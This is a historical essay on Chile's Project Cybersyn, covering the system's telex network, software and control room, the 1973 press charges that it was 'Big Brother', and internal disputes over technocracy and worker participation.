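# Press and political reactions to Stafford Beer's Project Cybersyn: the Big Brother and technocracy charges

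## What was Cybersyn, and what information did it collect?

Project Cybersyn was a computer and communications system that Chile's government began to build in 1971 to help it manage the industries it was nationalising. In Spanish it was called Synco, from *Sistema de Información y Control*. The British management consultant Stafford Beer designed it with a team of Chilean engineers. It had four parts: a network of telex machines (typewriters that send text to one another over long distances), a set of computer programs called Cyberstride, a simulator of the Chilean economy, and a control room. Work ended with the military coup of 11 September 1973. By then only the telex network was in regular use.

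Soon after the project became public at the start of 1973, critics made two charges against it. Journalists and opponents of the government compared it to Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*, and feared that the state would use it to watch and command the country. The other charge was technocracy, meaning rule by technical experts instead of elected politicians or the people affected, and the project's own members disagreed about it. Beer replied that the system devolved power and that he meant workers to use it. Judging these charges requires knowing how much of the system existed and what data passed through it.

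### Chile in 1971

Salvador Allende, a Socialist, won the presidency in 1970 with about 36% of the vote, backed by Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties. His opponents held a majority in Congress, and most of the press was hostile. The United States funded opposition parties and opposition-owned media, as the historian Eden Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, and severely restricted Chile's foreign credit.

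Allende promised to bring the largest industries under state control by legal means, and he moved quickly. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, according to *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), Medina's essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. Workers sometimes seized their factories against the president's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list for takeover, as Medina shows in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). The Christian Democrats, the main party of the centre, accused the government of abusing legal loopholes and proposed requiring an act of Congress for every further takeover. The opposition therefore saw a system for running the nationalised sector as a means of managing companies that the state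 should never have had.

The factories were hard to run. The government appointed its own managers, called interventors, under a 1932 decree, and the coalition parties divided the posts among themselves with little regard for competence. Some interventors were capable, but others were corrupt. In some factories, workers refused to take orders from a manager who belonged to another party.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for much of this. As a student, Flores had worked for the Chilean branch of Beer's consulting firm and had read Beer's books. Beer had no university degree, but he had directed operations research at United Steel, Britain's largest steel company. He was known for applying cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to running firms. In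 July 1971 Flores wrote to ask him for advice. Beer offered to give up any of his other contracts to take part, and he arrived in Santiago that November. He made eleven visits of about two weeks each and was paid $500 a day.

Beer was the project's scientific director and Flores its political director. Raúl Espejo of CORFO became its overall head late in 1972, when Flores moved up into the government. *Cuadernos de Beauchef*, a University of Chile journal, gives Espejo's title as director of operations. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, Espejo (2022) described the project's aim as helping the economy out of its bureaucratic past and towards a modern society.

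### What Beer meant by control

Beer's vocabulary hurt the project, because he called it a system of control and most people take "control" to mean giving orders. Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) explains that Beer meant self-regulation, the ability of a system to adapt to internal and external changes and so survive. For example, sweating and shivering keep body temperature steady without any decision on our part, and a doctor steps in only when they fail.

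Beer called control in the ordinary sense "a crude process of coercion" and thought it could not work on anything as complicated as an economy. His reasoning relied on the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, which holds that a regulator needs as many possible responses as the thing it regulates has possible states. A few officials in Santiago could never match the variety of several hundred factories, so most of the regulating had to happen inside the factories. Senior managers could do more good by redesigning the structure than by issuing instructions. This is an argument about what works, so it gives the centre a reason to leave a factory alone only while the factory is coping.

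Beer turned these ideas into the Viable System Model, which describes how any lasting organisation holds together and is based on the human nervous system. It has five levels. System 1 consists of the units that do the work, such as a firm's plants. System 2 carries information between them and upwards, System 3 manages daily operations, System 4 plans for the future, and System 5 sets the overall direction. The top two levels intervene in production only when the lower three fail to solve a serious problem, so the units keep as much autonomy as the cohesion of the whole allows. The same pattern repeats at every scale, so that a plant is a viable system inside a firm, the firm inside a branch of industry, and the industry inside the nation. Beer had reserved System 5 for the president, but when he explained the model to Allende in November 1971, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el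 pueblo*" (the people). The team drew CORFO and its enterprises as viable systems, but Medina found that the nationalised firms never adopted the structure in their management.

### The four components and how far each one got

The telex network, or Cybernet, came first and worked best. Chile had about fifty computers, most of them outdated, and the project could get time on only one of the state's mainframes. But the previous government had bought 400 telex machines and left them in storage. The team used telex machines to link factories to a telex room at CORFO, where staff punched the incoming figures onto cards for the computer. The network was running by March 1972 and kept growing. Roberto Cañete, who led this work, sometimes won over reluctant factory managers by promising them a free telex machine. In his early reports, Beer wrote of control in "real time", but each firm could send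 its figures only once a day.

Cyberstride, the software that checked those figures for significant changes, was only partly in service. The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version, which produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. Isaquino Benadof and other engineers at ECOM, the state computer company, worked on the permanent one. By May 1973 the system included 26.7% of the nationalised enterprises, or more than a hundred, according to a message from Allende to Congress cited in Medina's doctoral thesis, *The State Machine* (2005). Inclusion did not guarantee that a firm used the results or sent its data on time. Benadof recalled that having to remind managers every day to report frustrated him more than the computer delays. Neither he nor Espejo had the authority to make a factory comply.

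The economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let officials test policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton, a British systems engineer, did most of the work in England while a Chilean team checked the calculations. They had a tentative model of the whole economy by September 1972, but CHECO remained an experiment, and Beer admitted that "no-one was anxious to place reliance on the results".

People mostly remember Cybersyn's control room, or Opsroom, for its looks. Seven chairs stood in a circle inside a hexagonal room lined with screens. There was no table or paper, and the chairs had large buttons in their armrests instead of a keyboard. A prototype was ready in Santiago at the end of December 1972, and Allende visited it. It could do very little, and the government never ran the economy from it. Allende still asked the team to move the room into the presidential palace on 8 September 1973,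 three days before the coup.

### One figure on its way through the system

A hypothetical limestone crusher at a cement plant in northern Chile illustrates the intended procedure. Before the system could handle the crusher, engineers had to study the plant, decide that the crusher was one of its few most important processes, and determine its capability, the output it could reach under existing conditions.

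Each day the plant would report the crusher's actual output by telex, and the computer would divide it by the crusher's capability. A hypothetical crusher that could deliver 1,000 tonnes a day and delivered 800 would score 0.8. Because the ratio has no units, it put a cement plant and a textile mill on the same scale, and someone who knew nothing about crushers could read it.

Output goes up and down for trivial reasons, so a score of 0.8 might mean nothing. Cyberstride compared it with earlier days' scores and estimated whether it was ordinary variation, a single odd result, a lasting drop or the start of a trend. A warning went to the plant's manager only if the program found a real change. The manager could then deal with the fault in any way that seemed sensible until a time limit ran out. The engineers had set this limit in advance, based on how long a fault of that sort should take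 to fix.

The system was designed to alert the next level of management only if the score had still not recovered. Beer called this alert an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. (Medina's thesis also applies the term to the first warning, but Beer used it only for the signal sent above the manager.) For the cement plant, the next level would have been the CORFO committee in charge of its branch of industry. If the committee also failed to fix the problem, CORFO's general management would be alerted, and the hardest cases would go to the control room. In practice, the warnings did not always follow this route.

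How often the committee gets involved depends heavily on how long a manager has to fix a problem before the committee is alerted. The software would run equally well with a long or a short limit. If the limit is long, the manager of the cement plant has weeks to find a spare part and never hears from Santiago. If it is short, every lasting dip in output reaches the committee by the end of the week.

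### What the factories reported

The team asked each plant for about ten figures on raw materials, stocks, the output of key processes, and absenteeism. Some plants also reported their energy use. Medina's counts vary from about five variables in the 2006 article and five to seven in the thesis to ten to twelve a day in Jacobin. The number probably differed from plant to plant.

By any of these counts, Cybersyn collected little data. At the time of the coup, the state had full or majority ownership of 420 firms. Medina calculates that at five to seven figures per firm, the complete system would have handled slightly fewer than 3,000 variables; at twelve per firm, it would have handled about 5,000. In the 1960s, Soviet planners had considered a computer network that would have had to handle around fifty million variables. Beer wanted the number small because he believed that managers do their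 jobs worse when they have too much information. As a side effect, most of what happened in a factory stayed invisible to the government.

None of the indicators that Medina describes concerned a named person. The closest was absenteeism, which factories reported as the percentage of the workforce missing on a given day. A factory had to know who had turned up to calculate this, but the figure it sent to Santiago contained no names. Nobody connected with the project seems to have stated outright that it held no personal records, so that conclusion rests on the descriptions of the indicators, which are consistent on this point. The engineers treated absenteeism as a measure of "social unease". The state was therefore using a production system to collect a daily measure of the mood in its factories, though it could not identify individual workers from it. Managers were more exposed because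 each plant had only one interventor, so a run of bad scores pointed to that person even if no name was attached.

The telex machines carried other messages as well as Cyberstride's figures, because operators could type anything into them. In October 1972, the government learned how useful this could be.

### The strike of October 1972

That month truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in. Some forty thousand truck drivers stopped work, stopping shipments of food, fuel and raw materials. The strikers aimed to halt the economy and, Medina writes, to prepare the ground for a coup.

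Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace, with others for transport, energy, food supply and the like, and connected them by telex and a private telephone network. The Cybersyn telex room at CORFO became the command centre for industry. Twenty machines ran there at once, and Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. When a factory was running out of fuel, its staff could report it, and CORFO would pass the message to another factory that had some to spare. Staff also found out which roads were open and where trucks were available. Gustavo Silva, responsible for energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the roughly two hundred trucks whose drivers stayed loyal to the government.

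The telex network helped the government survive the strike, but the rest of Cybersyn contributed little. People read the messages, telephoned one another and made decisions without needing ratios, clocks or a futuristic room. "Forget technology," Flores said of the arrangement, which he saw as a network of "normal people". *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* treats this view as too simple, since those people could not have acted so quickly without the machines.

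CORFO had installed the network to collect production figures, but during the strike it also helped the government defeat its opponents. Officials kept using it afterward to compile a daily report on production, transport and points of crisis, which a messenger carried to the palace. They relied on it again when the truck owners struck a second time in August 1973. Flores became minister of economics soon after the first strike, and the first newspaper reports about Cybersyn appeared in January 1973.

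## What did the British and Chilean press say about Cybersyn in 1973?

On 7 January 1973 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, ran a story about Cybersyn under the headline "Chile run by computer". Beer had been working on the project for fourteen months, and neither he nor the Chilean government had announced it. According to Barrionuevo (2008), in the New York Times report *Before ’73 Coup, Chile Tried to Find the Right Software for Socialism*, the headline appeared as word of the experiment was beginning to leak out. The Observer said the team had worked in some secrecy so that the opposition could not accuse the government of Big Brother tactics. A Chilean magazine made the Big Brother comparison about two weeks later.

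### The leak and the planned announcement

The team had wanted to introduce Cybersyn on its own terms. Beer was due to present it on 14 February in a lecture at Brighton Polytechnic. On the Chilean side, according to Medina, speeches, pamphlets, reports and folk songs presented the system as a populist experiment and a step towards a new socialist modernity. There were also plans for cartoons, films and factory murals. The Observer published its story more than five weeks before the lecture. By the time Beer could explain in public what he meant by control, British readers had already seen the words "run" and "computer" together, and a Chilean magazine had linked his name with Big Brother.

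*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* interprets these first reports using the ideas of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that inventors need other people to take up their work and lose control of it when that happens. Cybersyn was especially vulnerable to this because hardly anyone outside the project had seen it. The control room prototype was about a week old when the story broke, and journalists had little to go on except descriptions of what the system was supposed to become.

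The headline was wrong about Chile in January 1973. Cyberstride only printed warnings for people to act on, and even in May it covered only about a quarter of the nationalised firms. The control room looked more automated than anything else in the project, but its displays were slides of charts that designers had drawn by hand. Buttons in the armrests moved the carousels of projectors hidden behind a wall. Medina compares the effect to the Wizard of Oz.

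The ambition the Observer described was the team's own, however. Medina recounts that the team planned to connect every firm in the nationalised sector to a central computer in Santiago. In October 1972, around the time of the truck owners' strike, Beer wrote that the target was "to make Chilean industry fully effective in one year". Anyone who took his reports at face value could have reached a conclusion close to the Observer's headline.

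It is harder to say whether the project was secret. The government had not publicised it, and Medina found that even some top members of the administration did not know about it. Patricio Taulis, who managed the Yarur textile mill's finances, recalled that the workers there had never heard of the system, although the mill was one of the first factories to be connected. Yet consultants in London, engineers at several state agencies and factory staff were all involved, and a government that was serious about hiding the project would not have included so many people. CORFO also regarded it as a marginal experiment, so many officials may have kept quiet about it because they did not think it mattered. But if the Observer was right about the motive, the government had foreseen the Big Brother charge and made it more believable by keeping the project quiet.

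### Ercilla, Qué Pasa and the March election

Ercilla, a centrist Chilean newsmagazine, took up the story in its 23–30 January issue under the headline "El 'hermano mayor' de Mr. Beer" ("The Big Brother of Mr. Beer"), which Medina calls an obvious allusion to *1984*. The headline is partly a joke, since *hermano mayor* is also ordinary Spanish for "older brother". It also made a foreign consultant the face of the project, although a Chilean minister had started it and Chileans were doing most of the work.

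The right-wing magazine Qué Pasa was harsher, titling its article "Plan secreto 'cyberstride': la UP nos controla por computación" ("Secret plan 'Cyberstride': Popular Unity controls us by computer"). Because of the word "us", a reader who saw only the headline would probably have imagined files on private citizens, although none of Cyberstride's known indicators concerned a named person. The plan was also no longer secret, since Medina's thesis dates the article to 15 March, two months after the Observer's story and a month after Beer's lecture.

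The dates also matter because of the congressional election on 4 March 1973. The Christian Democrats and the parties of the right ran as an alliance, hoping to win two-thirds of the Senate, enough to remove Allende from office. They fell well short, and Popular Unity won about 44% of the vote, more than Allende had received in 1970.

The charge suited the opposition's campaign. The Christian Democrats already objected to the way the government had acquired its companies, and they could easily see a computer system for managing those companies, built without any public announcement, as similarly objectionable. Ercilla published its article about five weeks before the vote, early enough to influence the campaign, but Qué Pasa published eleven days after the vote, if Medina's date is right. One article in a centrist magazine is weak evidence that Cybersyn was a campaign issue, and the opposition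 had stronger material in the shortages and rising prices that voters faced every day.

There is even less evidence that politicians took up the charge. Medina concludes that critics from the opposition parties portrayed the system as a form of Big Brother, but her Chilean examples are the two magazine articles. She does not quote a speech, name a politician or cite a newspaper alongside them, not even El Mercurio, the leading conservative daily. The Chilean historian Fernández Abara (2013), reviewing her book, wrote that important sectors of public opinion feared the project and that the opposition press and some foreign media promoted these fears. But his review relies on Medina's research, and magazine headlines are weak evidence of what the public thought.

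Beer remembered a different reaction from the opposition parties. He said some of their members wrote to congratulate him on the design but rejected its emphasis on worker participation. Beer is the only source for this story, and he had an obvious reason to enjoy telling it. If it is true, some of Allende's opponents liked this way of managing industry and objected mainly to giving workers a part in it. That would weaken the Big Brother charge, since these opponents would have been happy to use the system themselves. It would also be awkward for Beer, because they apparently saw no difficulty in separating the tools from the politics he had attached to them.

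### New Scientist

In Britain, the most substantial early coverage appeared in the weekly magazine New Scientist, which published Joseph Hanlon's article "Chile Leaps into Cybernetic Future" on 15 February, the day after Beer's lecture. Medina groups it with a piece John Adams wrote for the magazine Science for People that spring. In her summary, both writers criticised Cybersyn as too centralised and abusive of the Chilean population.

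This objection was more serious than the Observer's headline because it did not depend on a computer running anything. A government can use information to command people even if humans make every decision. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* is fairly sympathetic to Hanlon here. It describes some of the criticism of Beer as ill-informed, but argues that it took "little political imagination" to see how another government could use the same system for centralised control. Hanlon's worry about what the system could become was therefore reasonable, but the charge that it was already abusing Chileans was much weaker, because most of the system was not in regular use.

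A month later, on 15 March, New Scientist printed a letter from Herbert Grosch of the US National Bureau of Standards. Grosch was a prominent figure in the computer industry and the namesake of Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. The rule favoured large, expensive computers, and Chile had very few of those. Grosch refused to believe that Beer's team could have built a major new model within a few months in such a "strange and primitive hardware and software environment".

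Grosch had a reputation for being cantankerous, but Medina points out that he knew something about Chile, having travelled to Santiago in the late 1960s to advise the previous government on computing. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* also finds in his letter an assumption that only rich countries pioneer modern computing. Both points seem fair, since Grosch knew what equipment the Chileans had but underestimated what they could do with it.

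His doubts about CHECO, the economic simulator, were the best founded. Building a model of a national economy in a few months was as hard as he thought, and officials never relied on the result. He was wrong about the rest of the system. The telex network and the temporary version of Cyberstride had been running for about a year when his letter appeared, and neither required a powerful computer.

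Grosch also disliked the idea itself. "I call the whole concept beastly," he wrote, adding that it was fortunate for Chile that it was "only a bad dream". He thus made both objections that Beer faced that spring, that the system threatened freedom and that nobody could build it. He could hold both because he was condemning a plan and denying that anyone had carried it out, but as descriptions of Chile in 1973 they cannot both be right. If Medina's dates are correct, Qué Pasa told its readers that a computer was controlling them on the same day that New Scientist printed Grosch's letter dismissing the system as a dream.

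### Beer's replies

Beer was tired of hearing that only the United States could build such a system. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, he replied that Cybersyn used simple technology such as telex machines, that he had excellent programmers in London and Santiago, and that the system was not automated because it depended on many "human interfaces". He added that the futuristic control room needed only "the managerial acceptance of the idea, plus the will to see it realized". He had finally found both "on the other side of the world", he said, a dig at his British colleagues, who had questioned his ideas for years.

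Beer's point about simple technology is convincing. Telex was an old and reliable way to send a few numbers across a long country, and the October strike had shown that it worked. His point about programmers is a weaker reply to Grosch, who was writing about conditions in Chile, because much of the early programming was done in England. Beer also made winning over the managers sound easier than it was. Flores and Allende supported him, but many factory managers remained unconvinced.

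Beer's remark about human interfaces was also a reply to the Observer. People handled the figures at every step and decided how to respond to the warnings, so no computer was running Chile. But this did not address Hanlon's criticism, since officials can misuse a system with people at every stage. Beer needed a separate argument that the design protected the factories' freedom, and he offered one in his Brighton lecture. Some of his Chilean colleagues had already told him privately that they had doubts about the draft.

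On 1 March Beer sent a telex to Espejo in Santiago, complaining that "accusations come from Britain and the USA" while invitations to build similar systems came from Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and South Africa, then under apartheid. "You can see what a false position I am in," he wrote. The invitations suggest that Hanlon was right to worry about who might want a copy, but they do not prove that the design was authoritarian, since the two governments may have known little about Cybersyn beyond what had appeared in the press.

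## Was Cybersyn technocratic? The dispute inside the project and the government

While the press argued about whether the state would use Cybersyn to control Chileans, people inside the project worried more about how much say the experts had. Beer said in his Brighton lecture of February 1973 that he rejected technocracy, and he wanted workers to run the system. But the engineers who built it dealt mostly with managers, and some of his closest Chilean colleagues thought he was neglecting politics.

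### What the government promised workers

Allende's platform promised workers a part in managing their factories without explaining how, and the parties disagreed. Some members of Popular Unity wanted to strengthen the existing unions, while others preferred new committees and assemblies. The MIR, a revolutionary movement to the left of the coalition, called for direct democracy in the factories. MAPU, the small party of young intellectuals to which Flores belonged, favoured a hierarchy of well-trained workers and managers, each doing an assigned job. The Christian Democrats wanted workers to own their firms and split the profits, which Allende thought would turn them into "pseudo-capitalists".

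In 1971 the government and the CUT, the national labour federation, agreed on rules for the nationalised firms. Each firm would have a council of five workers and six government representatives, including the interventor. Workers would also elect production committees, which could make suggestions but not decisions. By June 1972, 76% of public enterprises had adopted the rules in full or in modified form, according to figures Medina cites.

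Under the rules, workers had no say above the factory level. They also wanted seats on CORFO's sector committees, which each supervised a whole branch of industry, but the government gave them little support. Pedro Guglielmetti, who headed the joint committee of the government and the CUT on participation until late 1972, said that senior officials "from Allende down" did not regard the issue as vital.

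Cybersyn's sponsors promised more worker participation than this. Beer recalled that Allende stressed participation at their first meeting, in November 1971. At their last, in July 1973, Beer asked Allende how far he expected workers to control the economy, and Allende replied "el máximo" (the maximum). Beer is the only source for these conversations, but a 1973 CORFO report also named effective worker participation as one of the project's aims. For the opening of the control room, Beer drafted a speech in which Allende would call Cybersyn "a deliberate effort to hand to the people the power that science commands". None of the participants Medina interviewed could remember whether Allende gave it.

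### How engineers modelled the factories

Beer wanted workers to help choose each factory's indicators and estimate its capability because they knew their plants best. The project's engineers had explicit instructions to consult the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or went straight to management.

Tomás Kohn, an engineer at the State Technology Institute (INTEC), modelled several textile mills in 1972, including Yarur. He started with the interventor and then approached "the engineering side of the company". In a 2003 interview with Medina, Kohn called this "a fairly technocratic approach" that did not involve "speaking to the guy who was actually working on the mill". He could not recall the kind of participation that Beer described. Eugenio Balmaceda, who modelled forestry and construction firms, worked only with their directors. He explained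 the project in general terms to groups of workers and remembered them as "totally in favor", but said they could not have had many doubts about "a highly technical subject".

Workers at Yarur could have contributed a good deal to Cybersyn. The mill was among the first to set up the new committees, and its general assembly once rejected the annual financial report because parts of it were "incomprehensibly technical". The workers insisted on a version they could understand and use in later decisions. They could not make similar demands of Cybersyn because they did not know it existed. "There was no democracy," Taulis, the mill's finance manager, told Medina. He sent the mill's figures to CORFO himself, with perhaps one assistant helping.

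Medina looked for workers from any factory who remembered Cybersyn by attending union meetings, advertising in Chilean periodicals and contacting former labour leaders, but she found no one. This fits the engineers' account, which they had little reason to invent because it was unflattering to them. It does not prove that no worker had known about the system, since thirty years and a dictatorship had passed.

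The CORFO report cited two exceptions, INSA and Muebles Easton, where both executives and workers had discussed which indicators to choose, though it admitted that "there is much more to do in this area". At a third firm, MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, workers used the figures as a basis for bonuses that rewarded collective output. This account comes from Raimundo Beca, who was both the firm's interventor and the director of ECOM, the state computer company, so he had more reason than most managers to make the system work. MADEMSA dropped the system after he left.

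To estimate what a plant could produce, Cybersyn's engineers used time analysis, timing the steps of production. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* compares their techniques to Taylorism, a system of factory management named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor's followers timed each part of a job to find the fastest way of doing it, and managers then told workers to do it that way. This gave managers knowledge and control that skilled workers had previously held. The book warns that Cybersyn's engineers could have built the same relationship between managers and workers into their computer models without meaning to. A 2015 review of the book in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* went further, concluding that Allende's "cybernetic industrialism" had more in common with Taylorism than with human emancipation.

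The comparison is fair of the modelling, since outside experts decided what a factory could do and consulted mostly its managers. It is less convincing of the shop floor, because Cyberstride tracked the output of whole processes and did not time individual workers, and the book presents the harm as something that could have happened.

Beer was partly responsible for the engineers' shortcuts. One of his early schedules, "Programme Beat-the-Clock", set a target of October 1972 for finishing the whole system. Consulting a committee in every factory would have taken much longer than talking to one interventor and a few plant engineers.

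### Beer's proposal to put workers in charge

In December 1972 Beer wrote a report called "One Year of (Relative) Solitude". He had been excited by how workers had defended their factories, adapted machines to new tasks and distributed essential goods themselves during the October strike. He wanted Cybersyn to support this kind of self-organisation.

The report admitted that the team had "wrestled with the problem of technocracy in Cybersyn". Beer answered that "the workers themselves must man the team", with scientists helping them. Workers would model their own plants, because nobody knew a plant better than someone who had worked there for a lifetime. The control room would be "a place for the workers", and each factory would have a simpler room with a blackboard instead of screens. Beer compared the software to automated machinery, which people can operate without understanding how it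 works. He thought that once workers saw how useful the tools were, they would demand them.

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* notes that this resembles participatory design, a movement that began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions sought a say in the technology their members used. But the book also argues that it would have been impossible to give the workers as a whole control of Cybersyn, even if they had the skills, because only a few representatives could have exercised it. Studies of participation, including one of Allende's Chile, found that such representatives often grow apart from their co-workers and become a new group of administrators. The same problem applies equally to the elected councils the government was already setting up. It is a reason to doubt that Beer's plan would have ended rule by a few, but not a reason to prefer leaving the engineers in charge.

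Medina's thesis objects instead that workers were unlikely to demand more machinery, because they had resisted it since the early nineteenth century for making their skills less valuable and sometimes eliminating their jobs. This objection seems weaker, because Cybersyn did not automate anyone's work, as her later book points out. A simpler problem is that workers could not demand tools they had never heard of. By the time Beer wrote his report, Kohn and his colleagues had already modelled several factories without involving the workers.

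Beer also said that he had designed the control room with workers in mind and did not want it to become a "sanctum sanctorum for a government elite". The team chose an odd number of chairs so that votes would not be tied, and gave the chairs large buttons because few workers could type. But Beer also wrote that the buttons would remove "the girl" who would otherwise sit at a keyboard between the men and the machine. Medina argues that the designers thought of workers as men in factories and made no place in the room for women or clerical staff. When she asked Beer about this, he said that the decision reflected who held power in Chile, which was realistic but at odds with the project's aim of changing who held power.

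### The telexes about the Brighton lecture

Early in 1973 Espejo, Flores and Herman Schwember read a draft of Beer's lecture and telexed their comments. Schwember worked for the state copper corporation and was close to both Flores and Beer. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the three agreed that cybernetics might help the government make society more stable, but they were not sure that the government should always want stability. Espejo telexed that history moved through periods of balance and imbalance, and that imbalance "might be indispensable". This was a serious objection to a theory about how organisations survive disturbances, because Popular Unity had come to office to disturb the existing order.

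The three also objected that Beer treated the revolution as a problem of control and left out "the problem of power". Beer used "control" to mean self-regulation, which does not determine who should set a system's limits or whose interests those limits should serve. A factory can be stable while its managers ignore its workers. Espejo warned that if cybernetics neglected power, "there is the danger that cybernetics might be used for social repression".

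"I cannot write the next book in this one lecture," Beer replied. One lecture could not cover a whole theory of power, but he was avoiding the question. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* suggests that he might have given the question more thought had he known how much his critics would worry about repression. That seems generous, because the same fears had already appeared in the press and three of his most important colleagues were now raising them in private.

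### A management tool or a new form of government

Beer by then wanted to do much more than manage factories. In November 1972 he told Espejo that they were "only beginning the reformation of the whole process of government". By December he had redrawn the project as a system that began with the Chilean people and ended with the ministry of economics, with Cybersyn as only one of its inputs. His Chilean colleagues often called him a genius, but some also called his ideas politically unrealistic. Medina found that many of the engineers saw their work as primarily technical. They wanted to build a tool that would help as the economy grew more disordered.

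Espejo leaned towards this view. In May 1973 he wrote to Beer that ideological problems were "in a second place" for the time being, and that the team could "dismantle the bureaucracy" by modelling practical economic problems. Beer found him increasingly technocratic. Espejo had also sent the warning about power. The two positions are compatible, because an engineer who doubts that cybernetics can explain power has a good reason to use it for modest purposes.

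Most factory managers cared about neither the tool nor the revolution. *Beer's ideas*, an online essay, quotes an account of a cement-factory manager who learned that a coal shortage might halt production and travelled to the mine to resolve it. Cybersyn's warning arrived several days later. *Beer's ideas* notes that such delays gave factories little incentive to report their data. Even sympathetic managers had more urgent things to do. Juan Francisco Sánchez, who had been an interventor at Yarur before joining CORFO's textile committee, told Medina that "our urgencies were brutal" and had no patience with daily requests for data. He admired Beer's model and later used Beer's writings in his work as a consultant, but he thought of Cybersyn as a separate set of "technological tools".

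On 19 April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea, and that very few of the team ever presented it. He said people accepted Beer's work as long as it helped them to manage in the old way more effectively. "It is not even a halfway revolution," he added, and it might increase bureaucracy. When Medina showed Kohn the letter thirty years later, he exclaimed at how arrogant he had been. But the letter shows that one of the engineers who practised technocracy on the project was also complaining about it at the time.

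That spring Beer thought about resigning. The team had grown since the October strike, and he disliked having no contact with most of its new members. The blog post *Cybernetics and Planned Economies* (2018), quoting a New Yorker article, also attributes his frustration to the project's growing bureaucracy. Beer wrote that "if we wanted a new system of government," it seemed they were not going to get one.

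He developed this complaint in "On Decybernation: A Contribution to Current Debates", a memo dated 27 April, eight days after Kohn's letter. Beer feared that Chile would end up with "an old system of government with some new tools". Worse, if people took the invention apart and used the pieces for other purposes, the pieces "could become instruments of oppression". He called on the government to treat the whole system as "an instrument of revolution". He argued that Marx and Lenin had written about who should own production, but that a complex modern society also needed a new way of regulating itself.

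In the memo, Beer answers the engineers who wanted only a tool, but he also partly concedes the case of Cybersyn's critics by accepting that the technology could serve oppression if it were separated from the organisation he had designed around it. By his own account, this separation was already happening, since the telex network and Cyberstride were in use while the factories kept their old management.

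### Where ministers, agencies and parties stood

Flores, one of the project's founders, is the only minister in Medina's account of this dispute, which does not describe a cabinet debate about technocracy. He had come to believe that technology could do little to save Chile from political and economic collapse. He later said the control room was "not going to stop tanks and planes and bigger strikes". Around March 1973, by then minister of finance, he moved Kohn and another engineer from Cybersyn to his ministry to work on the national finances. A week after the Brighton lecture, Beer wrote that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed". According to Schwember, Flores resented Beer for interfering in his relations with Allende and other senior politicians.

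The state agencies presented Cybersyn inconsistently. CORFO endorsed worker participation in its report, but ECOM illustrated the project at a data-processing conference with a drawing that put a mainframe at the centre, captioned "Our friend ... the computer!" In a later paper, Schwember drew diagrams with a worker at the centre, but he also wrote that workers should learn to accept expert advice, and even demand it, to "avoid confusion of their role".

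The coalition parties had positions on worker participation, but Medina does not report any on Cybersyn. The closest thing to a public charge of technocracy came from textile workers, who met government officials for three days in July 1972 to review the first year of nationalisation. They had few other complaints, but they criticised CORFO's textile committee as bureaucratic, undemocratic and too reliant on technicians. Most of them had never heard of Cybersyn, but under Beer's design, this committee was the next to be alerted when a mill failed to correct a problem. Cybersyn would therefore have given more information to a body that workers already considered too powerful.

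On 2 August 1973 Beer wrote to Allende to ask for training programmes for workers. He warned that without some solution to the question of participation, "all that we have achieved may well be wasted". By this time he wanted workers to learn to build the models themselves, without depending on experts, but he still expected them to follow a cybernetic method that others had already worked out. Flores believed that Allende saw the project as marginal by then. The team had drawn up plans for the training, but the coup came less than six weeks after Beer's letter, before they could carry them out.

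## Did Cybersyn centralise control, as critics said, or spread it, as Beer said?

In his February 1973 Brighton lecture, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", Beer argued that Cybersyn would protect the autonomy of Chile's factories by limiting what senior officials could see and when they could step in. The project's telexes show that officials in Santiago learned of problems sooner than this design allowed. Some critics argued that even a perfectly built Cybersyn would threaten freedom, because Beer's theory took its goals for granted.

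### Beer's case at Brighton

In the lecture, which Thomas (2006) quotes in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, Beer described people as independent, with "a right of individual choice", but also as members of a society that has "a right of collective choice". Neither right could be absolute. If every factory does as it likes, a failure in one can halt several others before anyone reacts, and if a ministry decides everything, it cannot keep up. Beer called these extremes "two absurdities for any viable system". He called the balance between them effective freedom, meaning the greatest autonomy that still lets the whole organisation work.

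Cybersyn was meant to balance central control and local autonomy through rules about who received information and when. When Cyberstride detected a problem, only the manager responsible would be warned at first. An algedonic signal, or alert, would reach the next level only after a delay agreed in advance. Officials higher up would see combined figures from many plants, so they could follow an industry without inspecting each factory. Nothing would be covert, so managers would know what the system measured and when their superiors would hear about a failure.

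Beer accepted that the algedonic signal cut into a factory's freedom. He thought this was necessary because a failure that nobody dealt with could endanger everyone else. He said a society "cannot sustain the risk of autonomic inaction" any more than a human body can.

He also listed the objection he expected: "It is Big Brother; it is 1984 already." He answered that the system worked in the open and held information back from the people at the top. Openness does distinguish it from Orwell's novel, where people never know whether anyone is watching them, but it does not prevent coercion. A manager who knows that head office will hear about a broken machine on Friday may feel more pressure than one who is unsure. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* also points out that anyone new to Beer's vocabulary would have found it Orwellian to hear that a system limiting freedom was really promoting it.

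Beer kept making the case after Brighton. In the 1973 Massey Lectures, a Canadian radio series published as *Designing Freedom*, he titled his talk on Chile "A Liberty Machine in Prototype". He argued that existing bureaucracies already restricted people's freedom, and that computers could either speed up those bureaucracies or help to replace them with something better. In 1981 he added a long account of the project to a new edition of *Brain of the Firm*. Thomas describes it as a story of mixed success. Most of Cybersyn was never in regular use, so its effect on people's freedom could not be tested in Chile.

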